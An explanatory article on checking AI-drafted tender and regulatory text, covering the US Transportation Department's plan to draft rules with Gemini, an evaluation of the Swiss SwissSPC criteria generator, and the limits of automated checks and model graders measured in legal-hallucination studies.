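# Human verification of AI-drafted procurement and regulatory documents

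## AI-drafted text in tenders and regulations

Human verification of AI-drafted procurement and regulatory documents means checking text written by a language model before a public body gives it legal force. A language model is an AI system that is trained on text and produces new text in response to instructions. Governments and their suppliers have begun to use these systems for regulatory content, which is text that states, interprets or applies binding requirements, such as the criteria in a tender, a draft rule or the legal reasons for a decision. Expert review is a check of the draft by someone with the legal or technical knowledge to judge it and the authority to reject it. Policy papers often call this person the "human in the loop".

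Much of this text is written for public procurement, the regulated process by which public bodies buy goods, services and works. Procurement accounts for about 13% of GDP in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD, according to the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*. *Generating and Evaluating Sustainable Procurement Criteria for the Swiss Public Sector* (Gao, Matoshi and colleagues, 2026) puts worldwide spending at roughly 10 trillion US dollars a year. However, the best-known plan to draft binding text with a language model concerns regulation.

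### The US Transportation Department's plan

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Gemini, Google's language model, to write federal transport regulations. ProPublica based its report on department records and anonymous interviews with six staff members. Daniel Cohen, the department's assistant general counsel for regulation (Global Government Forum, *US transport department 'to use AI to draft regulations'*, 2026), had written to colleagues about a demonstration of the new tools in December 2025. More than 100 employees attended the demonstration, and one recalled the presenter claiming that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations and staff could do the rest.

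At a leadership meeting in January, Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said a rule should go from idea to complete draft in 30 days, ready for the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal rules. He thought this was feasible because getting a draft from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. According to the meeting notes, he also said the department wanted "good enough" and did not need a perfect rule, or even a very good one.

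Twenty minutes is about one five-hundredth of the working hours in a 30-day month, so on Zerzan's figures almost the whole schedule would go to work other than drafting, such as settling the policy, checking the draft and clearing it with superiors. The 80 to 90 percent claim is harder to assess because it is one attendee's memory of a presenter's remark, and ProPublica describes no test behind it.

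Supporters argue that AI would speed up rulemaking. Complex federal rules take months and sometimes years to write, and the presenter dismissed most of the preambles, the explanations printed before the rules, as "word salad" that Gemini could supply. Some of the academics ProPublica consulted saw merit in a version of the plan in which rule writers use the model as a closely supervised research assistant and tell the public they are doing so. Much of a preamble is routine, but it also gives the agency's reasons for the rule, which a court will examine if someone sues.

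Staff objected that rule writing requires knowledge of the subject and of existing statutes, regulations and case law, and that a mistake could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. One employee understood the presenter to mean that rule writers would become proofreaders of machine output. Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer of the department, compared the plan to giving the job to a high school intern. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America raised the issue of staffing, as the department had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees after January 2025, including more than 100 attorneys. His objection bears most directly on verification, because the plan would still require enough qualified staff to check the drafts.

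The demonstration gave an example of what reviewers would be checking for. The presenter took a topic from the audience and typed the keywords into Gemini, which returned a document that looked like a Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, the public filing in which an agency sets out a rule it wants to make. One staff member recalled that it seemed to lack the binding text that goes into the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of federal rules. This is one person's recollection of one demonstration, so it doesn't show how often AI drafts omit that text.

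### What the department has done since

By the time ProPublica published its report, the department had used AI to draft a then-unpublished Federal Aviation Administration rule, according to a staff member briefed on the matter. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT AI Strategy Part III Compliance Plan* (2025), which predates the demonstration by two months, describes an internal assessment that found strong governance but a gap in the technical capabilities needed to use AI at scale.

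The main development of 2026 is the department-wide AI policy 1351.41 (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). Its header is dated 26 August, but its effective date still reads "JULY XX, 2026", so it is unclear when the policy took effect. The policy requires a qualified and responsible employee to review and validate the results whenever staff use AI for "a final DOT action document". New and high-impact uses need approval from the chief data and AI officer or, for aviation, from a delegate. High-impact uses include those where AI output is a principal basis for decisions with binding effect on health and safety.

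This is a firmer commitment to expert review than anything ProPublica's sources heard in December, but the policy never mentions rulemaking or Gemini, and its appendix of definitions has no entry for "final action document". Because a proposed rule is, by name, not final, it is unclear whether the duty to validate begins with the proposal or only with the finished rule. The policy also does not specify what the reviewer must check or how long the check should take. The department will delete prompts and outputs after seven days, although staff must first move any official records into a proper filing system. If they fail to, a later investigator will find it hard to tell which sentences came from the model.

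The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Consolidated Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), the department's public list of its AI uses, covers 1 October to 15 November 2025. That period ended before the December demonstration.

### Current use in government

Other American agencies have mostly started at a different stage, with public comments on proposed rules. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, an August 2026 item from the Society of Environmental Journalists, relays reporting that several agencies, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, use or test AI to work with these comments. Former federal officials warned in the same story that courts might overturn the resulting actions. The Yale Journal on Regulation describes how the Department of Housing and Urban Development and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau use a tool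 called SweetREX for regulatory work, and notes that private contractors build many such systems.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much drafting is done with AI. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Skerry (2026) recounts that the National Student Legal Defense Network sued the Department of Education in October 2025 to find out whether the department had used AI on public comments. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reported growing concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

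The OECD gives figures from a 2023 study of the AI functions that procurement platforms offer. Of these functions, 54% support planning and the steps before a tender, 31% support tendering, 4% support the supply phase and 11% run through the whole cycle. The percentages are shares of products on the market, so they do not measure how many authorities use AI or how many draft tender text with a language model. The common functions include spending analysis and the search for suppliers.

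The OECD's country examples also tend to be tools that sort, search or answer questions. Ukraine's ProZorro platform uses machine learning to predict the correct product code for a purchase. Chile's procurement observatory uses language models to look for irregularities in purchasing data, and North Carolina has a chatbot that answers state employees' questions about buying IT. The OECD found that AI in public procurement is fairly immature and that little research is dedicated to it, which helps explain why there is still little evidence on AI-drafted tenders.

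### The four kinds of tender requirement

A tender begins when a public body publishes its tender documents, the papers that tell bidders what it wants, who may bid and how it will judge the bids. Gao and colleagues divide the requirements in a Swiss call for tenders into four kinds. Suppose that a town wants to buy desks for its schools:

- Participation conditions are the minimum for taking part at all, such as legal and financial standing. The town may demand proof that a bidder has paid its taxes.
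- Selection criteria concern the bidder's capability. The town may ask for evidence that the firm has already furnished a school of similar size.
- Technical specifications describe the thing to be delivered. One sample criterion for furniture in Gao and colleagues' work demands that at least 70% of the wood carry a certificate of sustainable forestry.
- Award criteria decide which of the remaining offers wins. Price is the usual one, and the town may add points for a longer guarantee.

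The effect of an error in an AI-drafted tender depends on where it appears. In a town's tender for desks, if the model sets the minimum turnover for bidders too high, small firms drop out before anyone has evaluated their desks. A wrong percentage in the technical specification changes what the town receives and perhaps what it pays.

Errors in award criteria can change the winner without excluding anybody. Suppose a town intends to weight price at 60% and quality at 40%. Bidder A scores 90 on price and 60 on quality, and bidder B scores 70 and 85. A wins by 78 to 76. If the draft swaps the two weights and nobody notices, B wins by 79 to 72. The swapped version reads just as well, and its weights still add up to 100%.

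### From draft to legal effect

A procurement officer first gives the model an instruction, called a prompt, and any accompanying documents. The model returns a draft, and software may check it, for example to confirm that every field contains text. An expert then reviews the draft. Up to this point, an error has no legal effect, and correcting it takes little more than the time needed to find it.

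Mistakes in tender documents are harder to correct after publication. National laws differ in the details, but bidders calculate their offers from the published text and the authority has to judge the offers by it. An authority that spots a mistake before the deadline can usually publish a correction, but may have to give bidders more time. After the bids have arrived, changing the criteria would help some bidders and hurt others. Often the only clean remedy is to cancel the tender and start again, which wastes the bidders' preparation. Once the authority has made the award, a losing bidder may bring a challenge before a court or review body, which may be able to suspend or annul the decision. If nobody complains, the mistake passes into the contract.

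Gao and colleagues warn that vague or inconsistent wording makes bids hard to compare and raises the risk of legal disputes. They were writing about criteria drafted by people, so the human work that AI drafts are measured against has these faults too. Late corrections of tenders are also not new. Brazil's Comptroller General runs a tool called Alice that scans bids, contracts and public notices for fraud and other irregularities. The OECD credits its alerts with the suspension or cancellation of bids worth around 1.5 billion euros between 2019 and 2022.

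An American federal regulation becomes binding at a later stage than a tender does. The agency first publishes a proposal, which generally binds nobody, and invites the public to comment. It then issues a final rule with its reasons, and this text takes legal effect. According to Skerry, a court reviewing the agency's action tests whether it is reasonable and reasonably explained. The comment period gives outsiders a chance to catch an error before it becomes binding, but only if the error is visible in the proposal. If the agency has to change the rule substantially after the comments, it may need to propose it again. Once the final rule is in force, correcting its substance generally requires another rulemaking or a court judgment.

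### Retrieval and fluent error

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each from the continuations that its training has made likely. Skerry compares this to predictive text on a telephone. Current systems are more capable than that, since they can follow long instructions and work through legal material, but they likewise have no step that compares the finished sentence with the law. A criterion that requires 70% certified wood is as grammatical and plausible as one that requires 90%, so a reader can't tell from the fluency of the text which figure the town's own policy requires. Both figures appear in the furniture sample from Gao and colleagues, the lower as a basic level of ambition and the higher as good practice.

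Retrieval is the usual countermeasure. The software searches a collection of statutes, guidelines or earlier tenders for passages relevant to the request, adds them to the prompt, and instructs the model to write from them rather than from what it learned in training. If the documents are short enough, the software can include them whole. A Swiss system that drafts procurement criteria supplies its model with official guidelines as sources.

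Retrieval partly answers Skerry's objection that a model draws on everything in its training data, including junk science, when it should keep to the official record. It can put the right passage in the prompt, and a reviewer can open the same document and compare. But the search may return a guideline that the authority has since replaced, or miss the paragraph containing the exception. Rulemaking records are also long, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, although newer models accept far more than older ones did. Even with the correct passage in the prompt, the model may turn a recommendation into an obligation or attach a real citation to a claim that isn't in the source. Such a draft lacks source support, which requires that a cited source exists, is in force and contains what the draft attributes to it.

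Confident prose also affects its readers. At a July 2025 event that Newhouse (2025) covered, a speaker called it "deeply problematic" that users rely on an answer because the system seems confident. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants.

A reviewer who checks a draft line by line will also not see what the model left out. Skerry argues that people verifying an AI-built rulemaking record must confirm each item and search for missing ones, which would probably take longer than having experts assemble the record from the start. She gives no timings, and Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in rulemaking, so her estimate still needs to be tested by measurement.

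## A Swiss system that drafts procurement criteria

SwissSPC is a desktop program that uses a language model to draft sustainability criteria for public tenders in Switzerland. Researchers at the University of Zurich and Bern University of Applied Sciences built it, and Gao and colleagues published an evaluation of it in March 2026. The evaluation compares the program's output in some detail with an expert's own work, a comparison that few studies of AI-drafted tender text make.

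Matoshi, Rolshoven and Stürmer (2024) note in *Zero-Shot Award Criteria extraction via Large Language Models from German Procurement Data* that recent Swiss legislation requires public spending to take account of economic, environmental and social responsibility. Procurement officers therefore need criteria that turn a general aim, such as sustainable forestry, into a requirement that a bidder can meet and an official can verify.

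SwissSPC produces a catalogue of criteria for a whole sector, and officers choose from it when they write a tender. An error in the catalogue can therefore end up in every tender that uses the faulty entry.

### From guidelines to a table

Gao and colleagues' process starts with official guidelines, mainly the European Union's Green Public Procurement criteria and the Swiss government's Toolbox for sustainable procurement. A human sustainability expert manually compiled a reference catalogue from such guidelines for each of seven sectors, as a standard for judging the model's output. The catalogues contain 632 criteria in total, from 60 each for furniture and printing services to 144 for construction.

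To generate a new catalogue, the user selects a model and a sector. The user can also adjust the prompt and upload the guidelines as PDF files. The full prompt is 875 words and sets out the background, the problem, the task and the output requirements. The software can also search the web for further sources and give the model an existing expert table as an example.

The model returns a table, which the software converts to an Excel file. Each row has a topic, called an "area of action", a criterion that belongs to one of the four kinds of tender requirement, and three ambition levels. In the furniture sample, the top level requires certificates for all the wood and proof of the chain of custody for all suppliers.

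Each criterion must also come with the web address of its source. This saves the reviewer a search, but the source may not support the criterion. Gao and colleagues found that the rule lowers the risk of invented references but that a person still needs to check them.

If the connection to the model fails, or the table comes back incomplete or in the wrong format, the software retries up to five times. The wording can differ between attempts, which the researchers accept in exchange for a complete table. The software retries only for these faults, so a correctly formatted row with the wrong percentage would pass on the first attempt.

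It is unclear how much the reference catalogues helped the model. The formal description of the method lists reference criteria from the same sector among the inputs, but a later passage omits them and calls the method "zero-shot", meaning that the prompt contains no worked examples. Gao and colleagues also cite the furniture table as an expert table that the software can use as an example. If the prompt for the furniture catalogue included furniture criteria, the furniture results would overstate what the model can do in a sector that has no expert catalogue yet.

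### How the software scores a table

Gao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. GPT-4o tended to write short tables, so they ran it ten times and kept the most complete result.

The software first compares the topic of every generated row with the topic of every reference row. It uses BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are from the numerical representations that a language model assigns to their words. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, then pairs the rows one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. For each pair, the software calculates the BERTScore of the two criterion texts, and the average over all pairs is the table's "quality". Two more figures follow:

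coverage = number of generated rows / number of reference rows

harmonic score = 2 × quality × coverage / (quality + coverage)

Gao and colleagues treat coverage as a sign of completeness, but it is only the number of rows in the draft divided by the number of criteria in the reference catalogue. Suppose the catalogue for school desks has 60 criteria. Draft A has 30 rows, each correctly restating a different criterion, so its coverage is 30/60 = 0.5. Draft B has 60 rows about catering, so its coverage is 60/60 = 1.0, although it contains nothing the town needs.

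The quality figure should show that draft B is useless, but the harmonic score can hide this again. If draft A has a quality of 0.8 and draft B has 0.5, draft A scores 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.3 = 0.62 and draft B scores 2 × 0.5 × 1.0 / 1.5 = 0.67, so draft B ranks higher.

The published results have the same weakness. Multiplying each coverage figure by the size of the reference catalogue gives the number of rows that each model wrote:

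| Sector | Reference criteria | GPT-4.1 rows | GPT-4o rows | o4-mini rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 79 | 50 | 12 | 40 |
| Furniture | 60 | 50 | 15 | 20 |
| Lighting | 101 | 50 | 14 | 20 |
| Transport | 106 | 50 | 18 | 50 |
| Construction | 144 | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| Printing services | 60 | 50 | 16 | 50 |
| Communication devices | 82 | 50 | 10 | 82 |

Coverage compares the number of rows a model wrote with the number the expert wrote, so o4-mini's coverage of 100% for communication devices means only that the two numbers were equal. GPT-4.1 wrote 50 rows in every sector, and its coverage is 83% for furniture and 35% for construction only because the construction catalogue is longer. Most of o4-mini's row counts are also round numbers, which suggests that something other than the content of the guidelines determined the length of the tables.

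The quality of the criterion texts hardly varies. Of the 21 averages, 20 lie between 0.62 and 0.68, so differences in the harmonic scores mostly reflect how much each model wrote. Gao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1 had the best balance overall. GPT-4.1 has the highest harmonic score for criteria in five of the seven sectors. o4-mini leads in construction and communication devices, the two sectors where it wrote more rows than GPT-4.1.

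A few of the printed scores also don't follow from the figures beside them. For the construction topics, o4-mini has a coverage of 0.694 and a quality of 0.767, which should give a harmonic score of 0.73, but the printed score is 0.50. The researchers reported whichever of the two guideline collections gave the better result, so the figures in one line may come from different runs.

### The model grader

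Similarity to a reference text says little about whether a criterion is usable, so Gao and colleagues added a model grader, a language model that scores another model's output. They chose GPT-5-mini and instructed it to act as an expert in Swiss sustainable procurement. It reads one row at a time and gives a score from 1 to 5 on each of four scales:

- Technical correctness and relevance: whether the content matches current knowledge of sustainable procurement in Switzerland and suits the sector.
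- Completeness: whether the text explains what the buyer requires, why it matters and how the bidder can prove compliance, in at least three clear sentences.
- Ambition levels: whether the three levels differ in a meaningful way and become progressively stricter.
- Language: whether the wording is professional and fit for an official tender document.

The grader adds a justification of one to three sentences for each score and may suggest an improvement.

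The grading prompt contains the row but not the guideline it came from. GPT-5-mini therefore has to grade technical correctness from its training and cannot compare a threshold with the official figure. Grading row by row also can't reveal a missing criterion, because a missing criterion has no row.

### The furniture catalogue compared by hand

Two data scientists who knew Swiss public procurement compared a generated furniture catalogue with the expert's reference catalogue. The generated catalogue had 50 criteria, based on the Swiss Toolbox, and the reference had 60, giving 3,000 possible pairs. The annotators gave each pair one of five labels: the criteria are equivalent, the reference criterion covers the generated one, the generated criterion covers the reference one, they partly overlap, or they don't overlap.

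The software ranked the reference criteria by their similarity to each generated one, and the annotators could stop after repeated non-matches, so nobody read all 3,000 pairs closely. Gao and colleagues counted the skipped pairs as "no overlap".

The annotators gave the same label to 2,840 pairs (94.67%), but most pairs are easy to label. A criterion about glue, for example, has nothing to do with most other criteria in the catalogue. Two people who chose "no overlap" almost every time would agree on almost every pair, even without reading the text.

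Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator used each label:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two people each pick 95 of 100 pairs at random to label "no overlap", they will both say "no overlap" on about 90 pairs and both say "overlap" on less than one, on average. They therefore agree about 90% of the time, with a kappa of around 0.

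Kappa for the furniture catalogue was 0.520, which is usually considered moderate. This means the annotators achieved a little over half of the possible improvement over chance. Kappa and the raw agreement together imply a chance agreement of about 89%.

Chance agreement would be 89% if each annotator labelled roughly 94% of the pairs "no overlap". On that estimate, each found some overlap in only about 180 pairs, and they disagreed on 160 pairs. According to Gao and colleagues, the difficult cases were those in which one criterion partly matched or contained the other. These cases matter most for verification because a reviewer needs to know whether the generated criterion requires less than the official one. The annotators later discussed their disagreements and settled on a common label.

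The low kappa may be due more to the task than to the annotators' background, since even specialists often disagree about whether two requirements mean the same thing. In *Identifying Sustainability in Public Tendering*, Rolshoven, Matoshi and colleagues asked two experts in procurement and sustainability whether 100 sentences from Swiss tenders matched the official criteria that software had paired them with. The experts' kappa was 0.51, or 0.69 excluding the 12 cases in which at least one of them was unsure.

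Of the expert's 60 reference criteria for furniture, 8 had no counterpart in the generated catalogue. The other 52 had a full or partial match, but Gao and colleagues don't say how many were partial. An official who adopted the generated catalogue unchanged would miss those 8 criteria (13%) and whatever the partial matches leave out.

The generated criteria were also much shorter than the reference criteria, averaging 149 characters against 484, and they often left out content. The reference criteria frequently named a certificate, such as the EU Ecolabel, while the generated ones asked for evidence in general terms. One generated criterion called for "transparent reporting on sustainability aspects", with a sustainability report as proof. Almost any firm that publishes such a report could claim to comply, regardless of what its furniture is made of.

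Some requirements took up two rows. Criterion 41 required suppliers to show measures to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, and criterion 42 based the evaluation on the quality and scope of climate protection measures. Gao and colleagues interpret this pattern as an approximation of regulatory reasoning. It also raises the coverage figure, because each such requirement is counted twice. Bidders still can't tell from criterion 42 what would earn more points.

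The model added topics that the reference catalogue lacked, including anti-corruption and data privacy. The researchers think these could enrich the official lists, and an expert might well keep them. However, the Toolbox source for this catalogue did not cover them either, so a buyer who included them would need to find another authority for them or defend them as the buyer's own policy.

This comparison covers one sector, and the annotators had no stated expertise in furniture. Gao and colleagues explain that qualified evaluators for every sector are too scarce and expensive to recruit. The catalogue's 50 rows match the length of GPT-4.1's tables, so it probably came from that model. OpenAI has since released more capable models than the three in the study, and a newer one may well write fuller criteria and omit fewer.

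### What a procurement expert found

Gao and colleagues also asked one expert in sustainable public procurement to use the program. The expert generated tables from official documents and compared them with hand-made criteria from professional practice.

The expert judged the structure good. The program filled most of the required columns correctly, and the topics and criteria were coherent and plausible. The expert considered the tables a useful scaffold for early drafting.

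The main complaint was that the program often paraphrased or summarized a criterion when the expert needed the exact text of the source. This made the criteria harder to trace and less legally precise, and correcting them took a lot of editing.

A paraphrase can leave out acceptable forms of proof, as a German example shows. *Gutes Holz* (2022), a guide to responsible purchasing from the German branch of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), contains tender wording for wood. Under this wording, bidders can submit a certificate from FSC or from PEFC, another forest certification scheme, a comparable certificate, or individual proof that the wood meets the criteria of either scheme. SwissSPC did not use this guide. Its sample row on wood lists "certificates such as FSC or PEFC" but defines all three ambition levels by the share of wood with one of these two certificates. A joinery with good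 individual evidence and no certificate would qualify under the German wording, but it couldn't reach even the basic level in the SwissSPC table. This could also create a legal problem if the buyer has to accept equivalent proof.

The expert also found that the generated tables had fewer areas of action than the hand-made ones and lacked some criteria and ambition levels. The program had trouble with several documents at once and was sometimes unstable.

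The program occasionally invented numerical thresholds or ambition levels, which Gao and colleagues call especially problematic where compliance is critical. The table's design may contribute to this. The European Commission's *EU GPP Criteria for furniture* offer buyers two ambition levels, while the SwissSPC table has three, so a model working from the EU document has to leave a cell empty or fill it with something that isn't in the source. This is only a possible cause, because the researchers don't say which guidelines the expert used.

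All these findings come from a single user, and the study doesn't count the invented thresholds, so the findings show which errors occur but not how often. The study also doesn't time the editing, which weakens the paper's claim that SwissSPC can substantially reduce drafting effort. The program clearly produces a first table faster than a person could, but the time saved depends on how long the expert spends correcting it.

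### The case for staged review

Gao and colleagues describe SwissSPC as a decision-support tool and recommend reviewing the tables in two stages before anyone uses them. Software and the model grader first screen the criteria for valid structure, consistency and basic grounding in the sources. An expert then examines the points that need judgment, such as nuanced requirements and whether a buyer could enforce a criterion.

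This division of labour is sensible because specialists are scarce and shouldn't have to spend their time on empty cells and broken tables. The catalogue format strengthens the case, since one careful expert review of 60 furniture criteria can serve every town that later buys furniture from that catalogue. The expert also thought well of the structure, which suggests that the first stage can leave the specialist with a usable table.

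Some evidence suggests that a model grader can help. Rolshoven and colleagues gave three language models the same matching task as their two experts. Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed well with the experts, with a kappa of 0.754, while GPT-4o reached only 0.172. GPT-4o rejected about two thirds of the matches that both experts had accepted. None of the models accepted any of the 14 pairs that both experts had rejected. Wrongly rejecting a match is the safer error in a first screening, because a false alarm only takes up some of the expert's time.

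However, 14 pairs are very few, and the task was easier than checking a tender. The instructions allowed 70% and 80% to count as a match, which is reasonable for a survey of how common sustainability criteria are but far too loose for a draft in which the percentage decides who may bid. Gao and colleagues used a different grader, GPT-5-mini, and report that it identified similar patterns to the human annotators, but they give no figure for the agreement.

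Deciding what the expert should look at in the second stage is harder. Gao and colleagues call for "targeted" expert review, which saves time only if the first stage directs the expert to the right rows. The paraphrases and invented thresholds in the user study appeared in tables that were coherent, plausible and mostly correct in form, so a structural check would not flag them. To find these errors, the expert would have to compare every threshold and every mention of a certificate with the guideline, even in rows with high scores.

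The amount of expert work also depends on the sector. Gao and colleagues warn that where official guidelines are sparse or abstract, the program may write criteria that are correct in form but lack practical detail. *Using AI to identify sustainable procurement criteria in public tenders* (SocietyByte, 2026), by their co-author Luca Rolshoven, describes a similar problem with software that looks for sustainability criteria in existing tenders. In sectors with too few recommendations of their own, the software uses general ones and is less accurate. All seven sectors in the SwissSPC study had official guidelines, so the results come from relatively favourable conditions.

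In response to the expert's criticism, Gao and colleagues want to add a mode that copies criteria word for word and links each one to its place in the source. This would make the second stage much easier, because a reviewer could check that two passages match instead of judging whether a summary kept the meaning. The mode would not help with criteria the program left out.

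## What automated checks can and cannot establish

Automated checks are tests that software runs on a draft. They range from confirming that every field contains text to having a second language model read the whole document. If these checks come before expert review, as Gao and colleagues recommend for SwissSPC, the reviewer needs to know what passing them proves.

Suppose that a language model has drafted this clause for the town's school desks:

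> At least 70% of the wood in the desks must carry a certificate of sustainable forestry (Municipal Timber Guideline, section 4). Offers are due on 12 April 2027, 40 days after publication on 3 March. Each bidder pays a deposit of 1,800 francs, which is 2% of the estimated contract value of 90,000 francs.

The clause is wrong. Section 4 of the guideline sets the figure at 70% for office furniture but 90% for school furniture, and it allows suppliers without a certificate to provide equivalent proof.

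### Format, dates and fees

A format check compares a clause with a template and lists any faults. The template may require a percentage between 0 and 100, a source, a deadline and an amount in francs. The desk clause has all of them, so it passes. This proves that each element is present in the expected form, but not that 70 is the right percentage.

To check dates and fees, the software recalculates them from the publication date, the period, the contract value and the rate, then compares the results with the draft. Forty days after 3 March is 12 April, and a deposit of 2% on 90,000 francs is 1,800 francs, so a clause with those figures passes. This proves that the results follow from the inputs, but the inputs may be wrong. If the officer left delivery out of the estimate and the contract is really worth 110,000 francs, the deposit should be 2,200 francs, but the clause still passes with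 1,800. Somebody also has to decide beforehand how to count the days, for example whether to include public holidays.

### Whether the source exists and is in force

The software searches a collection of documents for the cited "Municipal Timber Guideline, section 4" and returns "found" or "not found". A pass proves only that the section exists, so the check would also pass if the model had cited the wrong section, such as one on paint.

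In *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of commercial legal research tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case with a working citation, but another judge wrote the opinion.

A "not found" result can also be misleading, because the database may be incomplete. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), which checks statute citations against a network of known citations, argues that the network's coverage determines how many false citations the check reports. A national legal database may well lack a town's timber guideline, and the software would then reject a valid reference.

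To check whether a guideline is in force on the date the clause will apply, the software needs that date and the guideline's version history. A pass proves that the cited text is current on that date, but not that it governs this purchase. The clause still passes if the guideline binds the town's offices but not the separate school board that is buying the desks. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper, argues that an authority must fit the jurisdiction, date, forum and stage of the proceedings, and also support the claim.

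A current source can also discuss law that has lapsed. Lexis+ AI described a California ruling, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez* for it. *Lopez* would pass a status check, but it is the decision that overturned *Arturo D.*

### Whether the source supports the claim

This check needs both the clause and the text of section 4. The two rarely use the same words, so a language model usually compares them and returns a verdict such as "supported". A pass proves only that the model classified the passage as supporting the clause. The desk clause could easily pass because section 4 contains the 70% figure, and the model would have to detect that the figure applies to office furniture to reject the clause.

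Magesh and colleagues measured how often three commercial legal research tools "hallucinate", meaning that an answer contains a false statement or cites a source that does not support the point. Between March and May 2024, they put 202 preregistered questions about US law to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, all of which retrieve documents before they answer. People with legal training scored every answer by hand.

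By this definition, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one in six questions, and Westlaw's tool on a third. Lexis+ AI gave correct and properly sourced answers to 65% of the questions, Westlaw's tool to about 42%, and Ask Practical Law AI to 19%. Ask Practical Law AI mostly failed by giving no usable answer or no source. Some errors were reversals, such as when Westlaw's tool reported the opposite of what the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States*.

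These rates are per answer, so they partly reflect length. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, and a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. The scoring seems sound, because a fourth person independently scored 48 of the answers and agreed with the original label 85.4% of the time.

The vendors disputed the results, and Thomson Reuters said its internal tests had found a lower rate. The products have since changed, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution for this reason. It also describes an April 2026 case in which a US appeals court dealt with a brief that a law office had prepared with CoCounsel, Westlaw's later tool. The brief cited real authorities, so it would have passed an existence check, but it contained false quotations and misleading arguments. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access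 to Justice?* (2025) described the same problem with the Westlaw and Lexis tools. These cases show that the error still occurs in practice, but not how often.

Newer tools have produced better results, although the tests covered different products. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with practising lawyers on 200 US research questions. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), the four products scored within four points of each other and were more accurate than the lawyers. Alexi's own press release on Business Wire reports 80% accuracy for Alexi and 71% for the lawyers. The market leaders are missing, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out, so this test doesn't show how much Westlaw and Lexis have improved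 since 2024.

Progress is less clear when a general-purpose model provides references from memory. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of false citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 produced false citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

All these tests concern tools that write answers. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested models as checkers by inserting errors into 1,300 short excerpts from legal briefs and asking five models to find them. GPT-5, which could search for sources step by step, found 84.4% of the errors. All the models did poorly on the subtler kinds.

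GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, was only 55.0%. If the F1 score and the detection rate describe the same set of flags, about 41% of the flags were correct. For every 100 errors in the briefs, a reviewer would receive 84 true flags and more than 120 false ones, and would still have to find the 16 errors that GPT-5 missed.

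### Similarity scores and model graders

A similarity check scores how close a draft's wording is to a reference text. If the reference clause requires 90% certified wood and the draft requires 70%, only one figure in a long sentence differs, which barely lowers the score. A correct clause in different words would probably score lower than this incorrect one. SwissSPC's quality figure has this limitation.

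A model grader reads the draft and returns a score. A high score for the desk clause would show that the clause has the features the grader associates with good tender text. Like SwissSPC's grader, a model grader can't look up the right percentage if the source is not in the prompt.

Graders do much better when they are given the rule. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models judge compliance with the EU's AI Act. A language model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk AI systems, such as credit-scoring software. It wrote some to comply with a particular article of the Act and others to breach it. Three legally trained people rated each excerpt from 1 (compliance very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The ten models then rated the same excerpts, with the article in the prompt.

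The researchers compared each model's ratings with the middle rating of the three experts. They used a weighted version of Cohen's kappa in which the penalty grows with the square of the difference, so confusing 1 with 5 counts sixteen times as much as confusing 3 with 4. Kappa ranged from 0.624 for OpenAI's o3 mini to 0.863 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's ratings were within one point of the experts' on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts.

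This is the best result for a model grader in the studies covered here, but an official should be careful about relying on it. A one-point error counts for little under the weighting, yet it can be the difference between "unclear" and "probably complies". The experts also agreed only moderately with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651 (1 would be perfect agreement). On one credit-scoring excerpt they gave ratings of 1, 5 and 5. A model can match the middle rating on such an excerpt even if the legal question is unsettled.

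The weaker models were also too lenient, which is more dangerous in a first screening than being too strict. o3 mini rated 54.2% of the excerpts above the experts' median rating and only 1.7% below it.

In *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content*, Purpura, Chen and Shinde (2026) tested a staged review of advertisements at the bank Capital One. The first stage ranks 460 rules by their relevance to an advertisement and keeps the top 50. On average, these included 89% of the relevant rules. In the second stage, a small language model compares the advertisement with one rule at a time. On artificial data in which half the advertisement-rule pairs were violations, the best version was right in 66.5% of cases and had a detection rate of 74.0%.

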